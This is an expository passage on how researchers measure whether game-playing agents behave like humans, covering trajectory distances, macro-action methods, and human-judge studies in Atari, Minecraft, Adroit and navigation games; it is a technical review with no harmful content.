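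Differences in playstyle similarity came mostly from the actions chosen on shared states. Across the 25 comparisons, the average similarity on those states ranged from 0.45 to 0.80, while the Jaccard index ranged only from 0.075 to 0.094. A harder version of the test started from a driver in the middle of the range, so similarity had to fall in both directions. In that version, playstyle similarity got only three of ten orderings right, and the Jaccard index got one. Many of the values differ by less than their spread between samples, so playstyle similarity seems to detect large changes of style more reliably than small ones.

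The TORCS values also show that a playstyle similarity score means little on its own. Two samples from the same driver, with the same settings, scored just 0.075, while the human and the agent in the worked example scored 0.115 even though they mostly disagree on the only screen they share. Like the 2020 index, playstyle similarity needs a comparison between two people as a baseline.

### When the Jaccard index does harm

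Lin and colleagues warn that the Jaccard index can't distinguish between players who have all visited every state, because it would be 1 for every pair, however differently they act. Their extreme case is a row of slot machines, where there is only one state and players' styles differ only in which arms they pull. They found the index useful when a game has many possible states and little randomness.

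Randomness causes the opposite problem, because two recordings by the same player then share few states. In the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Lin and colleagues saved an agent at ten stages of its training and tried to tell the ten versions apart. The original playstyle distance was right 98.9 percent of the time. Multiplying by the Jaccard index, as playstyle similarity does, lowered this to 71.3 percent, and the index alone was right 49.2 percent of the time.

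Minecraft Treechop looks more like 2048 than Pong in this respect, because every recording takes place in a new random world. Like the index, playstyle similarity is also capped when one recording is much longer than the other. Lin and colleagues avoided this by drawing samples of the same size from both players.

### Telling players apart is not the same as telling agents from humans

The Atari tests compare agents with one another and include no human players. The 20 agents in each game came from five training runs of each of four reinforcement learning algorithms that maximise the score. A high accuracy means that the measure can distinguish two training runs, but it does not show which one plays more like a person. The 2021 paper lists judging whether a program acts like a human as a problem for later work.

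The racing game had 24 human players, but the researchers told them which style to adopt. Some had to use the nitro boost in a consistent way, while others had to stay on the road or the grass, keep to the inside or outside of the track, or take corners by drifting or braking. People who follow such instructions are easier to tell apart than people who play as they like. Several of these styles also correspond directly to particular keys, and the playstyle distance still identified 81 percent of the recordings even when all screens counted as the same state.

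Better evidence on natural human play comes from the board game Go. Lin and colleagues took records of 200 people, from modest amateurs to very strong ones, and tried to match 100 games by each person to 100 other games by the same person. Using only the first ten moves of each game, playstyle similarity identified the right person 97 percent of the time, but this fell to 3 percent with one game in each set instead of 100. People evidently have habits that these measures can detect, given enough data.

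But this success also makes it harder to use the measure to judge how humanlike an agent is. If it can tell 200 people apart, then each person is some distance from all the others, and an agent that is some distance from every person may be no more unusual than any of them. None of these experiments tests whether agents are further from people than people are from each other.

A comparison with humans would also need a new encoder for the Atari games. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on a single agent's play per game, so it learned to keep the details that helped predict that agent's actions. It may lose details that people respond to, or work poorly on screens that only people reach.

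### Defining human-likeness by exclusion

In his 2025 dissertation, Lin doubts that the question these tests leave open has a single answer. People play in many ways, some of which conflict, and he compares these ways to members of a family who resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. An agent that copies one person might therefore play differently from another person. He proposes a "negative definition", which means listing behaviour that people would clearly not produce, such as shaking the camera rapidly or spinning on the spot, and then training agents to avoid it.

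Lin tried this in 14 games from DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person, three-dimensional tasks. He trained ordinary PPO agents and compared them with two modified versions. He penalized one version for shaking and spinning, which hand-written rules detected from its actions. He penalized the other for returning to a discrete state it had visited in the previous eight steps, but not for staying in the same state.

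The hand-written rules reduced measured unnatural behaviour by 84 to 100 percent. The loop penalty, which uses no information about what the buttons do, also reduced it in all 14 games, but by 7 to 99 percent. Scores under the loop penalty rose in five games, stayed level in one and fell in eight.

In one of the games, which involves finding a path through a maze in the sky, the loop penalty removed 99 percent of the unnatural behaviour, and the score fell from 16.6 to zero. An agent that stood still would avoid both penalties, because it wouldn't shake, spin or return to earlier states. Avoiding obviously mechanical habits may be necessary for human-like play, but it isn't sufficient. Nobody in this experiment watched the agents to judge whether they now looked human.

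### Predicting what a person will do next

A simpler way to compare actions needs no shared states. Researchers take human recordings, show the agent's policy each screen, and note the probability it gives to the action the person actually took. The recordings have to be held out, meaning that they played no part in training. The usual summary is the average loss over N frames:

L = −(1/N) Σ_t ln π(a_t | s_t)

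A lower loss means better prediction. On the screen where the human goes left 80 percent of the time, an agent that goes left 20 percent of the time has an expected loss of 1.33. An agent that goes left half the time has an expected loss of 0.69. A perfect copy of the human has an expected loss of 0.50 rather than zero because the human's choices vary.

Some studies instead count how often the agent and the person choose the same action, which can give a higher score to an agent that plays less like the person. If a person goes left 80 percent of the time and right otherwise, an agent that independently chooses with the same probabilities will match the person 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An agent that always goes left will match 80 percent of the time, even though the loss formula would give it an infinite penalty the first time the person went right.

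*Stack more levels* (2026) measured exact agreement in Mario on 95 held-out human trajectories. PPO agents trained with rewards for running, killing enemies or collecting coins almost never matched the human actions. Agents that learned directly from human play agreed most, but they no longer showed clearly distinct styles because the human recordings mixed the styles. Near-zero agreement is strong evidence that the button presses differ, but weaker evidence that the visible behaviour does, since an agent that always holds the run button could disagree with a walking player on every frame while both move right.

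Held-out prediction uses every screen the humans reached, including those the agent would never find. It ignores screens that only the agent reaches, so strange behaviour there does not affect the score. It also requires access to the policy, whereas playstyle distance needs only recordings. Slow human reactions add noise here too because they pair actions with the wrong screens, as Kanervisto (2020) found in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, a study of twelve games.

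### Why good predictions can still produce odd play

Behavioural cloning turns this measure into a training method. A network learns to predict human actions from recordings of people playing, then plays by taking the actions it predicts. If predicting each action well were enough for human-like play, behavioural cloning should produce it.

Results in Minecraft show that an agent can predict human actions well without playing well. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes an entry that came fifth in a 2019 competition based on the MineRL recordings. The agent's performance varied significantly depending on when training stopped.

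*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a model on far more data, about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. Another network estimated which buttons the players had pressed. After seven passes through these videos, the model became worse at predicting contractors' actions in a separate set of recordings. Yet its results in the game didn't noticeably decline, and versions trained further on selected data kept improving. The contractors may have played differently from the people in the videos, in which case worse predictions of the contractors' actions are only weak evidence about the model's general ability to play.

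The main reason for such gaps is that the next screen in a prediction test comes from the recording, so the agent's mistakes don't affect what it sees next. When the agent plays for itself, a small mistake can lead to a screen that people rarely reach. For example, it might turn slightly too far while approaching a tree and end up with its face against a rock. The training data has few examples of how to get out of that position, so the agent's next choice is likely to be worse. An agent that predicts nearly every human action correctly can therefore still spend minutes stuck.

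Practice in the game itself should reduce this problem, and *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) supports that explanation. Some of its agents learned only by behavioural cloning. Others also practised in the environment and earned reward when a second network, trained to distinguish agent behaviour from human behaviour, classified theirs as human. The agents that practised predicted held-out human actions less well than the others but did better on scripted tasks. Scores on the scripted tasks agreed more closely with people's judgments of whether agents had succeeded than the prediction loss did.

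A network can also predict a person's actions accurately for a trivial reason. At 20 frames per second, a person who changes buttons once a second repeats the previous action on 95 percent of frames. A network that can infer the previous action, for instance from the movement between frames, could therefore be right 95 percent of the time by always repeating it, even though it would never change buttons when playing on its own.

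An agent can also match human action probabilities on each screen but differ in timing. For example, a player might have to hold the attack button for 20 frames in a row to break a block, and people might press it on 95 percent of frames near a tree because they hold it down for long stretches and then let go. An agent that chooses independently on every frame, with the same 95 percent probability, has only a 36 percent chance of holding the button through any given 20 frames, so its attacks keep breaking off in a way that human attacks don't.

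These Minecraft and task results measure success rather than how human the agents look. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* tested this more directly on simulated robot-hand tasks. Judges took behavioural cloning for a human in 24 percent of trials, compared with 43 percent for the best agent. Playstyle distance would also miss faults of timing, because it too compares choices one state at a time. Lin and colleagues suggested measuring style on segments of trajectories as a next step.

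## Comparing whole trajectories

An agent that flicks its view left and right several times a second sees nearly the same screens as one that turns smoothly from left to right, so comparing the states they visit hardly distinguishes them. They differ in the order and timing of their movements. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) identifies excessive shaking and spinning as two major reasons why well-trained agents look non-human in 3D games. Both movements can help an agent search for targets, but people tend to avoid them because they are tiring.

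The paper's remedy is to count quick sideways shakes within a short window of *w* steps, which can contain at most *w* − 1 of them, and to penalise the agent accordingly. Lin used hand-written rules of this kind in his DeepMind Lab experiments. Such rules only catch faults listed in advance, whereas a distance between an agent's trajectory and a human one could in principle also detect unexpected ones.

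### Two distances

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two trajectories after stretching or compressing parts of them so that they line up as well as possible. Suppose one trajectory has the states x_1 to x_n, the other has y_1 to y_m, and d(x_i, y_j) is the distance between two states. DTW pairs the states from beginning to end. Every state needs at least one partner and may have several in a row, but the pairing can never go backwards in either trajectory. The DTW distance is the smallest total that any such pairing can achieve. A program finds it by filling in a table:

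D(i, j) = d(x_i, y_j) + min[ D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) ]

D(i, j) is the smallest total for the first *i* states of one trajectory and the first *j* of the other. The three options in the brackets correspond to moving forward in *x* only, in *y* only, or in both. The last entry, D(n, m), is the distance between the whole trajectories.

The Wasserstein distance, which Lin and colleagues applied to the choice of actions on a single screen, can also compare how two players divide their time among states. The calculation is the same, except that it moves shares of time between states instead of probability between actions. The example below uses the simplest version, without squares or square roots. Shuffling the frames of a recording would not change the distance, so it does not really compare trajectories. But it doesn't require sorting states into buckets, so two almost identical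 states always count as close together.

Suppose a player walks along a line from position 0 to position 3, one position at a time. The table compares this walk with four others:

| Other walk | Position at each moment | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long wait, then normal speed | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Repeated steps back | 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
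| Backwards | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 0 |

All five walks visit the same four positions, so the Jaccard index is 1 every time. For the half-speed walk, DTW pairs each position with its two copies, so the total distance is zero. Comparing the first four moments one by one would give 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The Wasserstein distance is also zero, because both players spend a quarter of their time at each position. A uniform change of speed affects neither DTW nor the Wasserstein distance. This is useful for comparing slow and fast people, but it also means an agent could move ten times faster than any human without increasing either distance.

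The walk with repeated steps back has a DTW distance of only 2, although a spectator might find it stranger than the backwards walk, which has a distance of 8. Both measures also require a distance between states, which is easier to define for a robot simulator's joint angles and object positions than for Atari screens.

### Agents built from pieces of human movement

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, used both distances to test a method called macro action quantization (MAQ). They tested it on Adroit rather than on Atari or Minecraft. Adroit has four tasks, in which a simulated robot hand must open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen to a target angle, or carry a ball to a target. Each task comes with 25 recordings of people completing it by controlling the hand remotely. They used 22 for training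 and kept three for testing.

A macro action is a sequence of actions that the agent carries out in full before choosing again. MAQ cuts the human recordings into overlapping sequences of eight or nine actions. A VQ-VAE, the type of network Lin and colleagues used to group screens, then compresses each sequence into one entry in a codebook of 8 or 16. Its decoder learns to reconstruct the actions from the entry and the current state, so the same entry can produce slightly different movements in different situations.

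Reinforcement learning starts after that. The policy picks a codebook entry, the decoder turns it into actions, and the hand performs them all. The agent still maximises task reward, but with movements that must resemble the recorded ones.

Guo and colleagues added MAQ to three existing algorithms and trained a behavioural cloning agent for comparison. SAC learns from task reward alone. RLPD also learns from task reward but mixes human recordings into its training data. IQL learns from the recordings first and then trains on the task.

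*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* introduced HiMAQ, a hierarchical version of macro action quantization, in May 2026. HiMAQ adds a second codebook two to four times as large as the original. The policy picks an entry from the large codebook, and the program replaces it with the nearest entry in the small one before decoding. During training, the small codebook summarises the large one, which is meant to make it cover human movement more closely.

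Both papers convert distances into scores so that tasks can be compared:

score = 1 − (agent distance − human distance) / (random distance − human distance)

A score of 1 means that the agent is as close to the test recordings as they are to one another. An agent that is no closer than random movement gets 0, and one that is even further away gets a negative score. The averages over the four tasks, using distances between states, are:

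| Agent | DTW score | Wasserstein score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.16 | 0.32 | 11% |
| SAC | −0.49 | −0.17 | 19% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.56 | 0.59 | 28% |
| SAC with HiMAQ | 0.63 | 0.63 | 32% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.38 | 14% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.63 | 0.64 | 39% |
| IQL with HiMAQ | 0.67 | 0.65 | 68% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.08 | 68% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 0.61 | 52% |
| RLPD with HiMAQ | 0.62 | 0.65 | 61% |

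MAQ makes a large difference with all three algorithms. Most of that difference seems to come from restricting the agent to human-like actions rather than from keeping those actions in sequence. When Guo and colleagues shortened the macro actions to a single action, RLPD with MAQ still got a DTW score of 0.46. Lengthening them to nine actions raised the score by another 0.10 and doubled the success rate.

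The further gain from HiMAQ is much less certain. It is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, and it depends on the size of the large codebook, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. When the large codebook was only twice the size of the small one, HiMAQ scored slightly below plain MAQ with RLPD (0.53) and IQL (0.62). With SAC, it scored higher than MAQ at every size they tried.

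The hammer task raises a more basic doubt about the distances. IQL with MAQ never drove the nail in, yet its DTW score was 0.64. IQL with HiMAQ succeeded in 87 percent of attempts, but its score was only 0.68. The score barely reflects whether the nail goes in, which is probably what matters most to a person watching.

The time limit may explain some of the failures. People took an average of 451 steps to drive in the nail, but the simulator stops agents after 200, so an agent that hammers at a human pace runs out of time. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit to 450 steps for RLPD with MAQ, its success rate rose from 56 to 72 percent. They write that its human-likeness scores held up, but all four of their distances increased. On the original scale, its DTW score would have dropped from 0.68 to about 0.50. Part of this may be because longer trajectories have more pairs to add up, but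 that doesn't explain why the Wasserstein distance also rose, from 5.20 to 6.17.

### What human judges thought

Guo and colleagues showed 19 people pairs of video clips, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and asked which showed the human. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would pick the agent about half the time. The judges picked RLPD with MAQ in 39 percent of trials, SAC with MAQ in 34 percent and IQL with MAQ in 32 percent. The rate was 24 percent for both behavioural cloning and plain RLPD, 19 percent for SAC and 13 percent for IQL.

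The researchers' slides for *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* describe the MAQ agent as "nearly indistinguishable from humans". That is a little too generous, because each agent appeared in 76 trials, and guessing alone would produce a rate as low as 39 percent only about once in twenty such tests.

The agent looks better in a separate ranking test, where the judges chose the more human-like of two clips, either of which could show an agent. Humans won 74 percent of their comparisons, RLPD with MAQ 71 percent, behavioural cloning 43 percent and SAC 14 percent. But a human and a good agent can both win often by beating weak agents. HiMAQ's ranking test left out the weak agents, and there humans won 71 percent and RLPD with MAQ only 48 percent. The best HiMAQ agent, also based on RLPD, won 54 percent.

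In HiMAQ's human-or-agent test, 22 judges each saw 24 pairs. They mistook the best agent for the human in 43 percent of trials and SAC in 18 percent. For the seven agents in both studies, the rates differ by at most two percentage points. With samples this small, chance would usually produce gaps of about six points, so it is unclear how independent a replication the second study is.

Every agent with MAQ or HiMAQ had a better distance score than every agent without, and judges mistook it for a human more often. Within these groups, the distance scores and the judges' verdicts agree poorly. IQL had the best distance score of the three MAQ agents but deceived the judges least often. Plain SAC was much further from the human recordings than plain IQL, yet more judges took it for a human. So the distances can detect large differences, but there is little evidence that they can rank agents that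 are fairly similar.

The judges' comments help explain the mismatch. Plain RLPD opened the door in 96 percent of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand, and one judge complained that it "opened the door rudely". It also drove the nail in with a single violent blow, where people would expect several lighter ones. Judges recognized other agents because they threw the hammer or failed to lift it. The verdicts therefore partly reflect skill, since failing an easy task is an obvious sign that the player isn't human.

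Real human clips sometimes failed the test. A HiMAQ judge rejected one in which the hand overshot the ball's target and corrected itself twice, apparently because the person was struggling with the remote controls. An agent that reproduced this jerkiness would match the human recordings more closely but look less human.

### Which clips the judges saw

For *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, the researchers recorded 25 attempts by each agent at each task, ranked them by a combination of success and measured human-likeness, and drew their clips from the top five. They say this closely follows MAQ's protocol, though Guo and colleagues' MAQ paper gives no rule for choosing clips.

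Applying the same top-five rule to every agent doesn't make the test representative. RLPD with HiMAQ moved the ball to its target in 23 percent of attempts, or about six out of 25. Its top five could all have been successes, so judges might never have seen the failures that made up about three quarters of its attempts. For an agent that never succeeded, the top five would all have been failures.

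The rule also makes the judges' verdicts a weaker check on the distance scores, because the human-likeness score helped determine which attempts they saw. The verdicts cover only attempts that scored well, whereas the published scores are averages over ordinary attempts. If movement that people would find natural sometimes scores poorly, this test would not reveal the problem, because the judges would rarely see those attempts. A fairer check would use randomly chosen clips, or test whether judges prefer an agent's high-scoring attempts to its low-scoring ones.

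### How far apart are two people?

Like the 2020 index and playstyle similarity, DTW needs a human-to-human baseline. Guo and colleagues include a human distance in their formula, but it is probably too small. They average the distances over all nine pairs of the three test recordings, including three pairs that match a recording with itself. Those three distances are zero, which lowers the average by a third. The published distances fit this explanation, since the other 22 human recordings are about one and a half times as far from the test set as the test set is from itself.

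Those 22 recordings offer a better standard. Putting their DTW distances into the formula gives these scores:

| Task | Other human recordings | IQL with MAQ | Success of IQL with MAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.80 | 0.84 | 93% |
| Hammer | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Pen | 0.48 | 0.55 | 42% |
| Ball | 0.71 | 0.52 | 20% |

The agent scores 0.63, and real human recordings average 0.62. By this measure, the agent is as close to the test recordings as other human recordings are, so its score does not mean that it is only 63 percent of the way to human movement.

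The hammer result shows why that still isn't enough to call an agent human-like. The agent never drove the nail in, yet it came closer to the test recordings than other successful human attempts did. This may be because the agent moves in an average way. If two people walk down a corridor, one a metre to the left of the middle and the other a metre to the right, they are two metres apart. An agent that walks down the middle is only one metre from each, although neither person walks there.

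Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, developed a statistical test for whether two players differ by more than random sampling would explain. The test is non-parametric, meaning it doesn't assume the movements follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

The test cuts recordings into short segments of 4 to 32 steps and subtracts the starting position, so that it compares movements and not places. It then measures the difference between two sets of segments, X and Y, with the maximum mean discrepancy:

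MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The function *k* is close to 1 for similar segments and close to 0 for very different ones. The formula therefore compares how similar each player's movements are to one another with how similar they are to the other player's. It gives zero if both players have the same distribution of movements.

To judge whether a difference is large, Colbert and Saeedi draw random samples from each player, calculate the discrepancy, and repeat this 1,000 times. They record the 10th percentile of the results. Next, they mix the two players' segments together, draw pairs of samples from the mixture, and count how often the discrepancy exceeds that value. If the players move alike, mixing makes no difference and about 90 percent of the new results exceed the 10th percentile. The more the players differ, the closer this percentage gets to zero.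 Larger samples reveal smaller differences, so percentages from experiments with different sample sizes are not comparable.

Colbert and Saeedi had two people, a PPO agent and a scripted agent collect tokens in the same 40 mazes. With four-step segments, the two people scored 70 percent when compared with each other. Compared with both people's combined recordings, the PPO agent scored 74 percent and the scripted agent scored zero. With 16-step segments, the two people were slightly more similar to each other (79 percent) than the PPO agent was to them (75 percent).

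This does not mean that the PPO agent was as human as the people, because the agent was compared with the two people's combined recordings, while the people were compared with each other. Half of the combined recordings come from each person, so a perfect copy of one person would have only a quarter of the discrepancy from the combination that the two people have from each other. Comparing the agent with each person separately would remove this advantage. The test also misses some obvious differences. The agent needed an average of 288 steps for each section of the maze, compared with 190 and 222 for the people, but the test uses segments of at most 32 steps, which capture little of such detours. It also wouldn't detect spinning on the spot, because it only uses the player's position.

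In a second experiment, Colbert and Saeedi used recordings from a commercial game in which human judges had already preferred one agent to another 78 percent of the time. Their test ranked the agents in the same order, scoring them 20 and 9 percent with four-step segments. Two random halves of the human recordings, compared with each other, scored 90 percent. Because the recordings were anonymous, the same person could appear in both halves, so this figure doesn't measure how closely one person plays like another. Random halves of one collection will score near 90 percent however much the individual players differ. The experiment shows that the agents differed from the human group as a whole, but not that they differed more than one person does from another.

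A useful baseline has to compare different people with one another on the same task, using recordings of equal length. Atari-HEAD's four players would provide six pairs for each game they all played. If an agent's average distance from the four were no greater than each player's average distance from the other three, there would be no grounds on this measure for calling its play less human than theirs. However, four people are too few to represent everyone who plays Atari.

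## Asking people, and training classifiers to replace them

People's verdicts can do more than check a calculated distance. Many researchers use them as the measure itself.

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that this tests whether people think the machine behaves like a human, not whether it behaves intelligently. The machine may have to hide its abilities, because fast and flawless arithmetic would give it away. This is a drawback only if the test is meant to measure intelligence rather than human-likeness.

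Philip Hingston brought the idea to video games with the 2K BotPrize, which he proposed in 2008. Judges in the contest tried to spot the bots in *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Świechowski and Ślęzak report that judges quickly rejected bots that kept repeating the same mistake. Judges could also identify bots that picked up items without looking at them. For *Street Fighter IV*, they cite an agent that adapted to its opponent's style and got a human-likeness score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary bots scored about 0.3, and the best human player scored only 0.67. An agent's score should therefore be compared with human scores rather than with the maximum of 1.

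Judges can play against the agent or watch recordings of it. Playing reveals things that a recording may not. One person who played against the agents in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* said that an agent felt more human whenever it seemed to adapt to their behaviour. Most of the larger studies use recordings so that many judges can assess the same play.

### Turning verdicts into a ranking

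When judges compare clips in pairs, the simplest way to rank the players is by the share of comparisons each one wins, as Guo and colleagues did. But that share depends on the opponents. TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel introduced in 2006, adjusts for their strength.

TrueSkill describes each player with two numbers. The mean μ is the current estimate of the player's level, and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. The system assumes that a player's performance varies from one comparison to the next, with a standard deviation of β, and that the better performance wins. The chance that A beats B is then

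P = Φ(t), where t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c and c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

Φ(t) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of t. If A wins, its mean rises by v × σ_A² / c, and B's mean falls by v × σ_B² / c. The factor v equals φ(t) / Φ(t), where φ(t) is the height of the curve at t. An unexpected result therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one.

The usual starting values are μ = 25, σ = 8.33 and β = 4.17. After one comparison between two new players, the winner has a mean of 29.2 and the loser 20.8, and the uncertainty of both falls to 7.2. If a new player beats an established one with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1, the new player gains 5.4 points and the established one loses less than 0.1. These formulas leave out draws, which the full system treats as evidence that the two performances were close. In the older Elo system, designed for chess, the winner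 gains as many points as the loser loses, and ratings have no estimate of uncertainty.

These ratings are relative, so the best of several poor agents gets a high rating unless human players are rated too. They also place all players on a single scale. If half the judges think smooth movement looks human and the other half think it looks mechanical, an agent that moves smoothly could end up in the middle, where hardly any judge would put it.

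### Minecraft in 2022

The largest set of judgements on Minecraft agents comes from the 2022 BASALT competition, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. The 63 teams had to build agents for four tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, penning up a pair of farm animals, and building a house that matched its village. The tasks had no reward function because qualities such as the beauty of a waterfall are hard to define in a formula.

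The organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Those who passed a short quiz on Minecraft then watched pairs of players attempt the same task from the same starting point. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published the judgements in *BEDD*, a dataset of 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges. The 17 players were the top 13 teams' agents, a behavioural cloning agent that the organisers supplied, an agent that acted at random, and two human experts.

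The main question was which player did the task better. These are the normalised TrueSkill ratings for the humans, the two best agents and the two baselines:

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | Behavioural cloning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
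| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

GoUp, the winning agent, combined hand-written scripts with networks that recognised things such as animals and caves. On average, it scored 2.08 points above the random agent and 1.44 points below the weaker of the two humans. These scores measure success at the tasks, not human-likeness.

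The judges answered a separate question about human-likeness: "Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)?" They could choose either player, call it a draw or mark the question as not applicable. Milani and colleagues report that no machine learning agent outperformed the humans on this or any other question.

They suggest using the random agent to check whether the judges' answers make sense. It should do badly on everything except avoiding damage to the village, which is easy for a player that achieves nothing. It came last in overall performance in all four tasks, so the judges were evidently paying attention. But an agent that presses buttons at random is easy to recognise, so the check doesn't show that the judges could tell a good agent from a person.

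Skill and human-likeness are also hard to separate in these judgments. Judges answered the question about human-likeness after several about the quality of the house or the waterfall, and just before the one about who was better overall. A judge who has just noted that a player built no house may be reluctant to call that player human. One judge wrote that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The two human players in the comparison were experts who co-authored the dataset, so they set a high standard. A child who wandered around without finding a cave might have received a low rating for human-likeness.

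Still, judges considered more than success. GoUp made waterfalls about as reliably as the humans did, but it did poorly on all the other waterfall questions, including human-likeness.

Each pair of players was compared fewer than six times per task on average, since seventeen players form 136 pairs, which makes 544 combinations with the four tasks. TrueSkill gains some precision by combining results from different pairs, but agents with similar ratings could easily swap places. Between 27 and 44 percent of verdicts were draws, depending on the task. In the 2021 competition, which used a small group of hired contractors, 80 percent were draws.

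Members of UniTeam later improved their agent, which finds a similar moment in human recordings and copies the actions that followed. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) claim that the agent shows human-like behaviour. It found a cave in 40 percent of attempts, compared with 15 to 30 percent for agents trained by ordinary behavioural cloning. The researchers also measured how quickly agents completed other tasks and how well their videos matched a written description. These results are evidence that the agent is capable, but an agent could do well on all these measures without looking human.

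All of these agents are from 2022 and 2023, so the results don't indicate how human a Minecraft agent built in 2026 would look.

### An agent that passed

Running from one place to another is easier to judge than building a house. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) used this task, with a character in a commercial 3D game having to reach one of 16 locations on a large map. The researchers trained two agents with PPO. The "symbolic" agent received its own position and the direction and distance of the target, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of its surroundings.

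Sixty people from the researchers' organisation each watched ten pairs of clips and answered the question "Which video is more likely to be human?" Six pairs showed a human and an agent, and four showed the two agents. The judges picked the human over the hybrid agent in 84 percent of comparisons and over the symbolic agent in 77 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

These figures suggest that the symbolic agent looked slightly more human. But when judges compared the two agents directly, they chose the hybrid agent as more human in 78 percent of comparisons in one half of the study and 62 percent in the other. Chance may explain the contradiction, since the clips differed and the gap between 84 and 77 percent is only just statistically significant. Devlin and colleagues suspect that a verdict also depends on what the judge has seen before. If so, rating agents on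 a single scale, as TrueSkill does, would not describe the verdicts well.

Two years later, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) used the same game for *Navigates Like Me*, in which they tried to build an agent that would pass as human. In recordings of the two earlier agents, they saw the agents swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move too slowly. They added a small penalty for each of these faults to the hybrid agent and gave it 12 turning angles instead of six, so that it could steer more gently.

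Fifty judges compared humans with the hybrid agent, 50 with the symbolic agent and 92 with the new one. Each judge saw six pairs of clips. Milani and colleagues calculated the proportion of pairs each judge got right and took the median across judges. To estimate the uncertainty, they used bootstrapping, which meant randomly drawing judges from the original group, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the median 10,000 times. An agent passes if the middle 95 percent of these medians includes 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing.

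The median was 0.83 for both older agents, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.00 for the symbolic agent and 0.83 to 1.00 for the hybrid. The new agent's median was 0.50, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.50.

The interval has no width because the scale is coarse, not because the result is certain. A judge with six pairs can only score 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on, so the median tends to stay on the same value. If every judge had a 55 percent chance of getting each pair right, the median would usually still be 0.5. The average over all 552 verdicts would be more likely to show such a small advantage.

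The rule also makes passing easier when there are fewer judges, because an agent passes whenever the judges fail to show that they can recognise it. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie close to 50 percent, say between 45 and 55. All 92 judges also saw the same six pairs, so more judges would make the result for those clips more precise but wouldn't provide new examples of the agent's play.

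None of this explains away the difference between 0.83 and 0.50. A few penalties and finer steering made the agent much harder to recognise, although it reached its targets about as quickly as the older agents.

### What judges look for

Milani and colleagues also analysed 395 of the judges' written explanations. Smoothness came up most often, making up about 40 percent of the reasons for calling a player human and 49 percent of those for calling one non-human. Judges also frequently mentioned whether the player seemed to be heading for a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings.

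Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often but interpreted it differently. The more accurate judges tended to see smooth movement as human, while the others more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Associating smoothness with humans happened to be correct for the older agents, which were jerky, but it would mislead judges if an agent moved more smoothly than any person. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on which agents are in the test, and may not carry over to newer ones.

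Familiarity with action games and with this game explained at most 6 percent of the variation in judges' accuracy. Milani and colleagues think experience mattered little because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect it to matter more in the full game. Judges felt equally sure of their verdicts on the symbolic agent and the new one, although they were usually right about the first and no better than chance on the second.

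The wording of the question creates another problem. Milani and colleagues wanted characters that players would find convincing, so they asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". That is different from asking whether a person is controlling the character, because people move differently in games. Players often run sideways to avoid being shot, and they jump off ledges that would injure a real person.

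The researchers checked 53 of the judges' explanations to see which question each one answered. In 40, it was unclear. Eleven were about how people play video games, and only two were about how people move in real life, which is what the form asked about. Both interpretations are reasonable, but an agent could satisfy only one of them.

### What the clips leave out

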